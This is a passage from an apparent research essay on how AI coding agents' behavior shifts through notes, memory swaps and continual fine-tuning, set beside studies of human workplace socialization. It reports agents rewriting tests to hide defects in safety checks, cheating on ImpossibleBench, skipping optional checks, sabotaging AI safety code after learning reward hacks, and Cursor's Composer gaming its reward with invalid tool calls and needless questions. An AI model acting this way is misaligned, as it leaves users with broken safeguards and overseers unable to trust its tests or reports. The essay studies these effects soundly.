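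The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the locked code was broken and the failing test was right. Each case involved a safeguard, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to anyone with an unknown role. The agent should have left the test alone and reported the problem. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent changed the test so that the defect no longer showed.

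| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Repairing stale tests did not worsen most of these models' behavior when they could read the full record of the work, but it did when they worked from written notes. The record includes the reason each test was out of date, which a short note may have left out, though Liang and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. Fable 5's low rates are harder to interpret because a safety filter ended 39% of its runs with notes. The model hid the defect in 9% of the remaining runs.

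In 79% of the cases where an agent hid a defect, it kept the test but changed the expected answer to match the broken code's output. For example, the permission test now required that a stranger be able to delete things. If a developer later fixed the code, that test would fail.

After a single repair job, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 hid more than half of the defects. Opus 4.7 hid about 11% after one job and 70% after five. The simple drift model described earlier, in which an agent closes a fixed fraction of the gap at each release, fits these results poorly. The change looks more like a single step that happens when the agent writes down a rule, much as the customer service agent changed after one refund. The rate for Opus 4.8 also varied, from 8% after five jobs to 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Each figure is based on only six notes, so the wording of one or two could account for much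 of that variation.

The effect of the same notes varied by model on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%. The increase was 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5, 4 for Sonnet 4.6 and about 1 for Fable 5. However, Liang and colleagues stopped long runs and counted them as honest. Among runs that finished, Opus 4.7 cheated 88% of the time without notes and 95% with them, so most of its increase probably came from finishing more often. Fable 5's rate among finished runs rose from 22% to 34%, which makes it look less resistant than its overall increase of about 1 point does.

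The users' requests in the original sessions were reasonable, and the repairs were correct. A team that searched for bad notes by looking for signs of misconduct would miss "when a test disagrees, update the test", which had been good advice ten times in a row.

### Do attitudes travel in notes?

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (February 2026) tested whether notes could pass on an attitude, as well as the procedures and preferences described so far. In 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and asked it to summarize a technical document. Half the agents had their work accepted quickly. A manager made the rest revise adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, how polite the manager was and the threat of replacement, then gave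 every agent a survey of political attitudes.

After the repetitive work, agents expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, and the largest change was in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Pay and manners made little difference. The shift was about 2% to 5% of a seven-point scale, or at most about a third of a point. Because the agents' answers varied so little, Sonnet 4.5's small shift still amounted to 0.6 standard deviations, a medium to large effect by the usual convention.

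In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote a note for a future instance of themselves working in a different setting. New agents read the notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, those given notes from repetitive work showed the same shift in attitude. The notes rarely mentioned politics but nearly always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro urged its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice".

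The essay doesn't give the size of this carry-over, and the researchers call the follow-up preliminary. Their prompt also asked for the most important things the agent had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites reflections that a working note on build commands would not contain. Some agents wrote as if they knew they were in a study. The researchers measured what agents said in a survey, not whether they worked less carefully. They accept that the agents may have been playing a mistreated worker, a role that is easy to continue when the note describes one.

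The agents reacted against their conditions, so even a large and lasting shift of this sort would not be drift toward a workplace norm. Nothing suggests that the manager or the other workers wanted radical restructuring. An agent that absorbed the local norm might instead have started rejecting other people's work without explanation.

### Swapping memories between agents

If notes can pass on an attitude, perhaps a full memory can pass on much of a personality. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, tested this by swapping memories. They ran a simulated social network of 50 agents, all using the same model. Each had a persona (a fixed description of who it was supposed to be) and a memory it wrote itself. In one run they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona.

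At intervals, the researchers copied the agents, swapped memories between the copies and gave each one a set of personality tasks. They scored the results by distance from the typical agent, with 0 as the center of the ordinary group and 1 as the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
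| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian memory moved it 59% of the way from the first row to the last, and giving it the authoritarian persona moved it 53% of the way. Alisch and colleagues report a slight advantage for memory, which the data support. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of 20 pairs of agents, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the gap is only about a tenth as large as either effect. In their supplement, they conclude that neither influence dominates, which is a better summary than saying that memory outweighs persona.

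All 20 pairs also used the same authoritarian agent. An agent with a vivid persona and dull memories might have given the opposite result. Because the authoritarian agent wrote its own memory, the memory contains much of the persona, and the experiment can't separate what happened to the agent from how the agent described it. The same problem arises in a workplace, where two agents with different training could write different notes about the same team.

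Alisch and colleagues make the stronger claim that agents in the running simulation disregarded their personas after a memory swap. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent by then. An ordinary agent given its memory also did nothing for 24 hours, and its private commentary sounded like the authoritarian agent's on every turn. The reverse swap had a smaller effect, as the authoritarian agent took 4 actions with the ordinary agent's memory, compared with 49 by the ordinary agent itself.

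These live swaps moved the conversation history along with the memory, and the history may have caused most of the effect, as it did in Vaid's experiments. The live results show that an agent's accumulated text can override its persona, at least in one direction, but they don't show that its saved notes alone can.

### What notes leave out

An agent can't fit everything it has learned into a note, and some kinds of knowledge are lost more than others. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured these losses with 56 small text-based puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Each set of rules fits in 300 characters, and an agent that reads them nearly always does well. Liu compared a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a series of eight agents that played once each and left the next a note of up to 300 characters.

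All six models did worse in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. For most models, eight agents passing notes performed about as well as one agent had after four games.

To find out why, Liu added two conditions. In one, each new agent received the full record of earlier games. In the other, the new agent received only a note, but the writer could consult the full record. Let M be the score of the single agent, F the score with the full record, C the score with notes written from the record, and R the score of the ordinary chain. The total loss then splits into three parts:

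M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

On the ten puzzles where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, the total loss was 2.59 marks out of a possible five. Changing agents accounted for −0.05 marks, so a new agent with the full record did as well as the original agent. Compressing the record once accounted for 0.82 marks, and summarizing earlier summaries for 1.82, or 70% of the loss.

Correct statements usually carried over from one note to the next, but missing facts were rarely added. For the two strongest models, a correct statement in one note was still correct in the next 87% to 89% of the time, while a wrong statement survived 49% to 60% of the time. A missing fact appeared in the next note only about 15% of the time. If the survival rates stayed constant, half of the correct statements would remain after five or six handovers, and half of the wrong ones after about one.

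This suggests that bad notes die out quickly when acting on them reveals the mistake, as it usually does in these puzzles. An agent that skips a test usually doesn't find out that doing so was a mistake, so the note "Skip the flaky payment test" would probably last about as long as a correct statement, even on a project where it is bad advice.

The missing facts are also a concern. In Liu's puzzles, chains tended to lose the rules that took several games to work out. In the shop, one release is enough to learn that skipping the test works, but it would take several to notice that the test fails only on Fridays, when the bank's test server is down. A chain of short notes could easily preserve the shortcut and never record the condition that made it reasonable. In the puzzles, giving the writers the full record helped, but asking them to mark what they had verified, or to keep a structured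 list of what was confirmed and what was still open, did not.

### Taking the notes away

In these experiments, removing the notes returned the agents to their earlier behavior, with no change to the weights. But deleting a note doesn't undo changes the agent has already made to the project. If the agent has rewritten a test to expect the wrong answer, that test stays in the codebase, and the next agent may see it pass and assume that the permission check works.

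In the transfer test, permissions from coding chores affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks. They also affected more than whether the agent asked for confirmation. In another set of tasks, no user was available, but the agent could run an optional check that would have revealed a problem without bothering anyone. With a note about not asking for confirmation, Sonnet 4.6 skipped that check in 66% of the coding tasks.

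The experiments on permissions and stale tests lack a comparison with an irrelevant note, but another experiment by Liang and colleagues partly makes up for this. Users asked for either kindness or rigorous criticism, and agents then assessed unrelated work. With notes about kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems 55% of the time when the user had supposedly written it, up from 21%. With notes about rigor, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Extra text alone wouldn't make agents more lenient in one case and harsher in the other.

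Agents often followed their notes even when the notes conflicted with explicit instructions. The prompt for the serious tasks told agents to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted, and the prompt for ImpossibleBench told them not to cheat. The serious tasks are a weak test, since an agent with a note saying that the user hates being asked could reasonably decide that asking isn't warranted. The ImpossibleBench results are stronger evidence that notes can override instructions.

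A change in behavior that carries over to new settings and persists despite a rule against it seems like a change in values, at least while the notes are loaded. The best candidate for such a change comes from a variation in which the user said only "you should prioritize speed here". Agents recorded this as a lasting goal in 77% to 99% of their notes, depending on the model, and tied it to the task at hand in only 32 of 575. Sonnet 4.6 then skipped the optional check in 72% of the coding tasks, more often than with a note about not asking. An agent that puts speed ahead of checking across tasks is weighing outcomes differently from before.

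But a mistaken belief would explain the same behavior. The notes described a user, and the agent may have skipped the check because it thought this user would want it to. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether the agent, keeping the same notes, would run the check for a different user who had never asked for speed. If it had, that would have shown that the agent had only misjudged the first user.

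Their agents also learned from direct requests and from repairs that were correct at the time, not from watching how a team behaved. Vaid's was the only experiment with notes that began like the shop example, with an agent seeing a colleague take a shortcut.

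## What continual fine-tuning adds

Deleting an agent's notes undoes most of what they changed. Continual fine-tuning stores what the agent learns in the model's weights, so deleting notes no longer removes it. Experiments show that this kind of training can change a model's behavior far outside the tasks it was trained on, and at least one company already retrains its coding agent on users' reactions, sometimes several times a day. But these results come from artificial tasks or from thousands of users pooled together, so they are weaker evidence of how training in a single workplace would affect an agent.

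### A lesson with no line to delete

Suppose the shop's agent keeps no notes, and its developer retrains the model on the shop's releases. Training on each release where the agent skipped the payment test slightly adjusts a huge number of weights. The model uses the same weights for all its work, so the change can affect anything it writes for any customer using that version.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) lists irreversibility among the features of weight updates, because developers can't undo a change in the weights as precisely as an edit to a text file. They can restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from an earlier date, but they lose everything the model has learned since, including the useful parts. If a company released a checkpoint every five hours and found a bad habit after a month, it would have about 140 checkpoints to search.

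The removal test also changes, because the tester has to compare the old and new checkpoints with no notes loaded. If they behave differently, the change is in the weights, but the test doesn't show which of the month's lessons caused it.

### Learning a new job without losing the old one

There are two common ways to fine-tune a model. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to make a set of example answers more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. At the shop, supervised fine-tuning might use records of how the developers prepared past releases, while RL might use their reactions to the agent's releases.

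Both methods can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. A standard precaution is to reward the model for the new task but charge it for moving away from the original. Training then maximizes

R(π) − β·KL(π₀‖π).

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training and R(π) is its average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. If the original model runs a doubtful test 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 for a new model that runs it 50% of the time and about 1.76 for one that runs it 10% of the time. With β = 0.2, going from 50% to 10% adds about 0.28 to the penalty, so training would make that change only if skipping the test more often raised the average reward by more than that. The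 penalty works like the pull of the original training in the earlier drift model.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that RL keeps a model fairly close to the original even without the penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, to compare RL and supervised fine-tuning at the same level of new skill. The RL versions kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised versions lost a good deal, most of all in mathematics.

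To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a much smaller network to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It could answer with any digit of the right kind, so many different behaviors were equally correct. Whichever training method they used, forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the original network on the new task (R² = 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The fit was looser in the language models, at 0.71. They then worked out which correct labels were closest to what the original network already did. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage comes from its tendency to find solutions close to the original network, not from the use of rewards itself.

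Reinforcement learning (RL) tends to keep a model close to the original because it trains on the model's own outputs, which researchers call on-policy training. Supervised fine-tuning can pull a model toward an answer that it would almost never have given. If the original model practically never skips a test, RL has almost no skipping to reinforce, even if the developers would reward it. Supervised training on a workplace's release records would teach the practice directly if those records included skipped tests.

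Later work mostly agrees that on-policy training causes little forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and suggests that the method could help preserve safety behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model acting as its own teacher learned a new coding task from its own outputs with little forgetting, while supervised training on the teacher's answers caused more. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot models on one task after another and found little forgetting with RL, but much worse results with supervised training. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible loss of instruction-following in several language models after RL.

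The main contrary evidence comes from *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), which trained models that handle both images and text on a more varied series of reasoning tasks. Forgetting was severe under both RL and supervised training. The paper attributes some of the earlier optimism to tests with a narrow range of tasks. That seems plausible, since a model is less likely to lose old skills when new tasks resemble old ones.

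*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. It also found that KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting. Developers often run supervised training before RL, and *TSRL* (2026) warns that RL may not recover everything lost in the supervised stage.

So RL probably does cause less forgetting, but this is weak reassurance about values. The language benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used cover things like general knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions, but not whether an agent refuses a harmful request or makes a backup. The KL divergence can also stay small when a rare action becomes much more common. If a model goes from deleting a live database in 0.1% of cases to 1%, the divergence is only about 0.007, far less than in either of the payment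 test examples.

### Safety lost in self-training

Besides the memory experiments described in the last section, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks. In Absolute-Zero, a model writes coding problems and learns by solving them. AgentGen generates simulated environments and planning tasks within them. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, generates harder tasks for itself based on its recent failures. None of these systems is designed to teach anything harmful.

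Shao and colleagues compared each model before and after training on standard safety tests, such as requests for dangerous information or malicious code. Every model trained on self-generated data became less safe. SEAgent also became less safe in most of the risk categories tested. After training, it carried out harmful or biased instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

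They then tested two Absolute-Zero models every ten steps over 200 steps of training. The models' safety declined gradually, whereas their customer service agent had changed suddenly after a single memory. The gradual decline is closer to what people usually mean by drift, and it would be harder to notice because no single step stands out as the point where something went wrong.

These results need some caution because Absolute-Zero started from base models, which had not yet been trained to act as careful assistants and so had less safety behavior to lose than a commercial agent. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and the two followed over time had only 7 billion. Without a comparison to other training of the same length, we also can't tell whether the self-made tasks weakened safety behavior or whether almost any further training would have. Still, Absolute-Zero learned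 from its own outputs through RL, and that evidently wasn't enough to protect its safety behavior.

This shows that an agent can lose caution just by practicing its job. There was no workplace, so the change was not drift toward a workplace norm either. If a company retrains an agent on one team's work and the agent becomes less careful, the company can't assume that the team taught it to be careless.

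### When narrow training changes broad conduct

Training data with an obvious flaw can also change a model's behavior well outside the task it was trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, including answers that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers.

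In the most informative control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. The code was identical, so the difference must lie in what writing it implied about the assistant. Giving a user dangerous code suggests ill will when the assistant does it secretly, but not when the user asked for it for a class.

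Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. It appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. However, the models that Betley and colleagues trained still answered most questions normally, and OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples could largely restore it.

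Both of these studies used supervised training on data chosen to be bad. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by RL in some of Anthropic's real coding environments, where those cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training afterwards made the model behave well in chat, but some of the misbehavior remained in agentic tasks.

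Here too, the meaning of the act seems to have affected what the model learned. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere.

If this carries over to workplaces, the damage done by training on a shortcut would depend on how the training data presents it. An agent trained on releases where the developers openly discuss a broken test server might learn something narrow about that test, but if people hid the skipped test from their manager, it might learn something broader about deceiving people. Nobody has tested this with a payment test, but the evidence suggests that removing the developers' explanations from training data, perhaps to save space, could make the result worse.

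### Cursor's production loop

Reward hacking also turns up when a company trains on real users. Cursor makes a coding tool with its own model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company retrains it:

1. Cursor releases a checkpoint, and developers use it for their work.
2. The software records how they respond, such as whether they keep an edit or send an annoyed reply.
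3. The training system collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
4. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
5. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for serious declines in performance.
6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes to users and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. This speed keeps the training on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that users react to almost the same model that their reactions train. In a comparison on live traffic, the method increased the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut waiting time by 10.3%.

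Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. In one, it learned to make an invalid tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so these failures never counted against Composer. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

In the second hack, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right thing to do, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from doing it more and more, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

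Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such hacks harder to get away with than a simulated test does, because people trying to get work done will complain. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is a fair point about broken requests and needless questions, which annoy people immediately, but it's much less convincing for the payment test. Users currently give Composer feedback within about an hour of an edit, long before a skipped test is likely to cause visible trouble. Training on their reactions would teach the model to skip the test even if everyone at the shop would be horrified by the eventual result.

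For now, a single company has little influence because the training pools a vast number of interactions, though habits that many teams share would still affect the model. Cursor is also exploring ways to tailor Composer to specific organizations or types of work, and Jackson and colleagues consider training on real interactions well suited to this. A tailored model would presumably learn a firm's naming conventions and preferred libraries, which customers would pay for, but the same rewards would also teach it which checks the firm usually skips.

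### Traits that spread with reward

In Cursor's two cases, the hack itself earned the reward. Training can also spread a trait that earns nothing, so long as it tends to appear in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking, and show that it follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that an observer can judge from the answer alone, the equation is

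ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and T is the average of s over all the answers the model might give. For each answer, ω is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose an agent skips a slow check in 20% of its attempts, and these attempts please users slightly more because they finish sooner. One training step makes these attempts 1.1 times as likely. The covariance is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02, so the agent now skips the check 22% of the time. Nobody rewarded skipping itself, and the training system might not record it. If the agent had never skipped the check, the covariance would have been zero.

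Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a very small language model (half a billion parameters) on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint that somebody had suggested a certain answer. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. The share of hints that were correct varied across runs from 10% to 90%. After 100 training steps, the researchers tested the models on questions where every hint was wrong. Models whose training hints had been correct at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong hints. The equation closely predicted the change.

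With four options, a hint that is right half the time beats guessing, so a model that is bad at arithmetic gains by following it. A more capable model might have learned to do the arithmetic instead. Still, the experiment has a close parallel at work. A team's advice is usually right, so an agent rewarded for good results there could learn to follow advice in general, including the occasional instruction to skip a test that works.

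The traits that dominate in the long run may depend on how varied the training is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

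Suppose a company trains on 1,000 releases from one team. A trick that works only for that team can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the company instead trains on ten releases from each of 100 teams, the same trick can earn a reward only ten times, but doing whatever the current team will approve of can still earn one all 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in the training lets reward-seeking take over even when it starts out very rare.

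But a trait also has to be present to begin with. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts a model's motivations from both how far each one leads to behavior that training reinforces and how likely the model was to have it in the first place.

The evidence on whether RL produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of RL and taught each one that its grader liked one thing while its users or developers liked another. Later versions favored the grader's preference more. In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the original result, but it suggests that RL doesn't always make a model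 prioritize what its grader likes.

### How firmly earlier training holds

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a simplified version of the question of how much work experience it would take to undo an agent's earlier training, which was meant to make it careful. The learner in the paper chooses between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. It counts how often its environment has rewarded each option, then chooses each roughly in proportion to its count.

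Suppose such a learner has seen 100 cases, 80 of which rewarded following the rule, and breaks the rule 20% of the time. Then it moves to a workplace that rewards only finished tasks. After 20 cases there, it breaks the rule a third of the time. After 60, it has seen 80 cases rewarding each choice and breaks the rule half the time. If it had started with 1,000 cases in the same proportion, it would have needed 600 new ones to reach that point. More extensive training takes proportionally longer to reverse, but violations increase well before the reversal.

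This protection weakens if the learner forgets. If it keeps only its latest 100 cases, it reaches the halfway point after about 38 cases in the new place, whether it had 100 careful cases before that or 1,000.

Language models don't keep counts like this. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks and found that keeping earlier experience mattered there too, but they caution that this doesn't establish how deployed language models behave. A model can forget a lot when training moves on to new tasks, so the version with limited memory may be the better guide. If so, a company that retrains an agent on its customers' work would need to keep mixing in the original safety training, because the amount the agent received in the past would have little effect.

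### Training on one team's work

None of these studies fine-tuned an agent on one real team's work and then measured its values. Shao and colleagues measured safety, but the models had made up their own tasks. The Betley and MacDiarmid groups measured broad changes in conduct after training that they had designed to include bad behavior. Cursor trains on real work, but its published results cover only edits, complaints and speed, for all its users combined.

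The existing results also suggest different outcomes for such a study. If Apollo Research's prediction is right, training on a single team should favor that team's habits, which would be drift toward a workplace norm, while training on many teams should favor pleasing whoever gives the rewards. The second outcome might be worse, because the agent would be only as careful as the firm it worked for and would pass most tests its own developers gave it.

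The earlier comparison of two firms could separate these possibilities. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on each firm's work, then deploy both at the third firm without notes. If the copies acquired local habits, they should act differently there. If both learned to seek approval, they should act alike and become less careful once managers showed they wanted a quick release. A third copy, trained for just as long on unrelated coding tasks, would show how much caution a model loses from further training of any kind.

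## How workplaces change human newcomers

Economists have followed workers who moved to a new region or gained new colleagues when their employers merged. These studies are close human equivalents of an experiment nobody has yet run with AI agents, in which copies of one agent work at two firms and are then compared at a third. They give the best estimates of how much a workplace changes what someone does, and one of them also shows how much of their earlier behavior workers keep after a move. Longer-running research, mostly based on surveys, describes how organizations bring newcomers in but gives weaker evidence of cause and effect.

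### Six ways to bring in a newcomer

Organizational socialization is the process by which a newcomer learns an organization's ways and becomes a member. In *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, Van Maanen and Schein (1977) argued that how an organization runs this process affects what kind of member it gets. They described six choices about how to run it, which they called tactics.

| Tactic | At one end | At the other end |
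|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Newcomers learn as a group | Each learns alone |
| Formal or informal | They train apart from the daily work | They learn on the job |
| Sequential or random | They follow a set order of steps | The steps have no set order |
| Fixed or variable | They know the timetable | They don't know how long it will take |
| Serial or disjunctive | An experienced member acts as a role model | They have no role model |
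| Investiture or divestiture | The organization affirms who they already are | It tries to strip that away |

Later researchers grouped the left-hand options as "institutionalized" socialization and the right-hand ones as "individualized". A large accounting firm that trains its graduates together for a month and then gives each one a mentor is near the institutionalized end. A small shop that hands a new developer a laptop and a list of failing tests is near the individualized end.

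Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Those who went through institutionalized, or structured, socialization reported less stress, less confusion about their role, more commitment to the organization and fewer attempts to change how their job was done. Those with individualized socialization rated their own performance higher. Structure seems to make newcomers more comfortable and more inclined to accept the job as it is. That is good if the job is well designed, but a mentor who always skips the payment test will presumably pass on that habit too.

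A 2007 meta-analysis led by Bauer pooled 70 studies of newcomers. It measured adjustment by whether newcomers were accepted by colleagues, understood their role, and felt able to do the work. Institutionalized tactics and newcomers' requests for information both correlated with better adjustment, though the correlations for requests were small, between 0.14 and 0.17 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Acceptance by colleagues correlated at 0.33 with job satisfaction and 0.21 with performance.

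*New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2024) updated the analysis with 183 studies. Institutionalized tactics correlated with the measures of adjustment at between 0.24 and 0.40. Among these tactics, the social ones, which are giving newcomers a role model and affirming their identity, had the strongest correlations, at 0.29 to 0.47. Training newcomers together and away from the job had the weakest. Of everything colleagues or bosses did, undermining newcomers had the strongest correlations with adjustment, at −0.39 to −0.50, although few studies have looked at this.

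Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the differences between newcomers. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a confident newcomer may attract more help. Only 40% of the studies in the update used data from anyone besides the newcomers.

A more serious problem is that newcomers can adjust to a workplace without changing their values. A developer who learns that the role includes skipping a test, feels sure of how to do it and gets on well with everyone who skips it would score highly on all three measures, even if they thought the practice was a disgrace.

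### Selection looks like change

A workplace can fill up with like-minded people without changing any of them. If a firm hires 50 careful programmers and 50 careless ones, and 30 of the careful ones resign in the first year, the careless share rises from 50% to 71%. A visitor could easily mistake this for the firm making people careless.

Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, tried to separate selection from change by tracking 171 new auditors early in their careers at eight of the largest US accounting firms. Chatman compared each recruit's values with the firm's when they joined and after they joined. Selection and change both appeared to contribute to fit. Recruits whose values already matched the firm's adjusted to it faster, and those who went through the most vigorous socialization ended up fitting the firm's values better than the others. The recruits who fitted best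 were also the most satisfied and stayed longest, so departures would have made the firms even more uniform.

The result on vigorous socialization is unusual in this literature because it concerns values, not just comfort or performance. But the firms did not assign socialization at random, and recruits who were already growing to like a firm may have participated more. Chatman also reported only "some support" for the hypotheses. The workplace's own effect is easier to isolate in people whose surroundings change for reasons that have little to do with their values.

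### Doctors who move

Cardiologists treating a heart attack can thread a thin tube into the patient's arteries within two days to find the blockage, which is often the first step towards an operation to clear it, or they can start with drugs and wait. American regions differ a good deal in how often doctors take the more aggressive course. *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* (Molitor, 2016) used this variation to study whether doctors treat patients differently after moving to another region. Its data came from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older Americans, and included 669,397 heart attacks between 1998 and 2012 and 19,945 cardiologists, 3,089 of whom moved.

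Molitor compared cardiologists who started in the same region and left for different ones. If O is the share of patients who get the aggressive treatment in the old region and D the share in the new one, the doctor's own rate changed on average by about

⅔ × (D − O).

A cardiologist who moved from a region at 40% to one at 55% would therefore treat about 10 percentage points more of their patients aggressively. Comparing hospitals instead of regions gives a higher estimate of 0.8. Molitor summarizes the range as 0.6 to 0.8.

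The doctors do not seem to have chosen regions that suited them, because before the move, those bound for aggressive regions practiced much like those bound for conservative ones. Missing equipment doesn't explain the result either, since it hardly changed when Molitor counted only hospitals with the necessary facilities. A lack of equipment would also have forced doctors who moved to less aggressive hospitals to give up their old style, but they kept more of it than doctors who moved to more aggressive ones.

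The whole change came in the first year, with none over the rest of the eight years that Molitor followed. Doctors who moved more than eight years after finishing their training changed about as much as younger ones. These results don't fit a well-known theory that doctors gradually learn a local school of thought, under which they should change slowly and experienced doctors should change less.

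The earlier drift equation can describe this if each step is a year and v0 is the doctor's old practice. The pull of the new place, a, is about 2/3, and the pull of the old one, b, is about 1/3. Because a and b add up to one, the doctor reaches the resting point in a single step, which is closer to a jump than to what most people would call drift.

Most of the change therefore looks like convention, but doctors do keep some of their old practice. Among cardiologists in the same hospital, those who had come from more aggressive regions remained more aggressive, by 17% of the difference between the old region and the new one. Molitor considers that figure a minimum. Together with the main estimate, it suggests that doctors keep between a sixth and a third of the difference. The cardiologist who moved from a region at 40% to one at 55% would still be 2.5 to 5 points below the new colleagues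 years later.

This is probably the best human evidence on whether people carry a practice beyond the place where they learned it. However, a doctor's surroundings include nurses, hospital routines, the legal climate and how easy it is to call a surgeon, so the study can't show how much of the effect comes from norms. Neither treatment was plainly wrong, so the study also offers little evidence on whether people pick up bad conduct as readily.

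### Advisers who get new colleagues

Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, studied clear misconduct among US financial advisers. They counted substantiated customer complaints, most of them about conduct that amounted to civil fraud, such as trading without permission or trading far too often to earn commissions.

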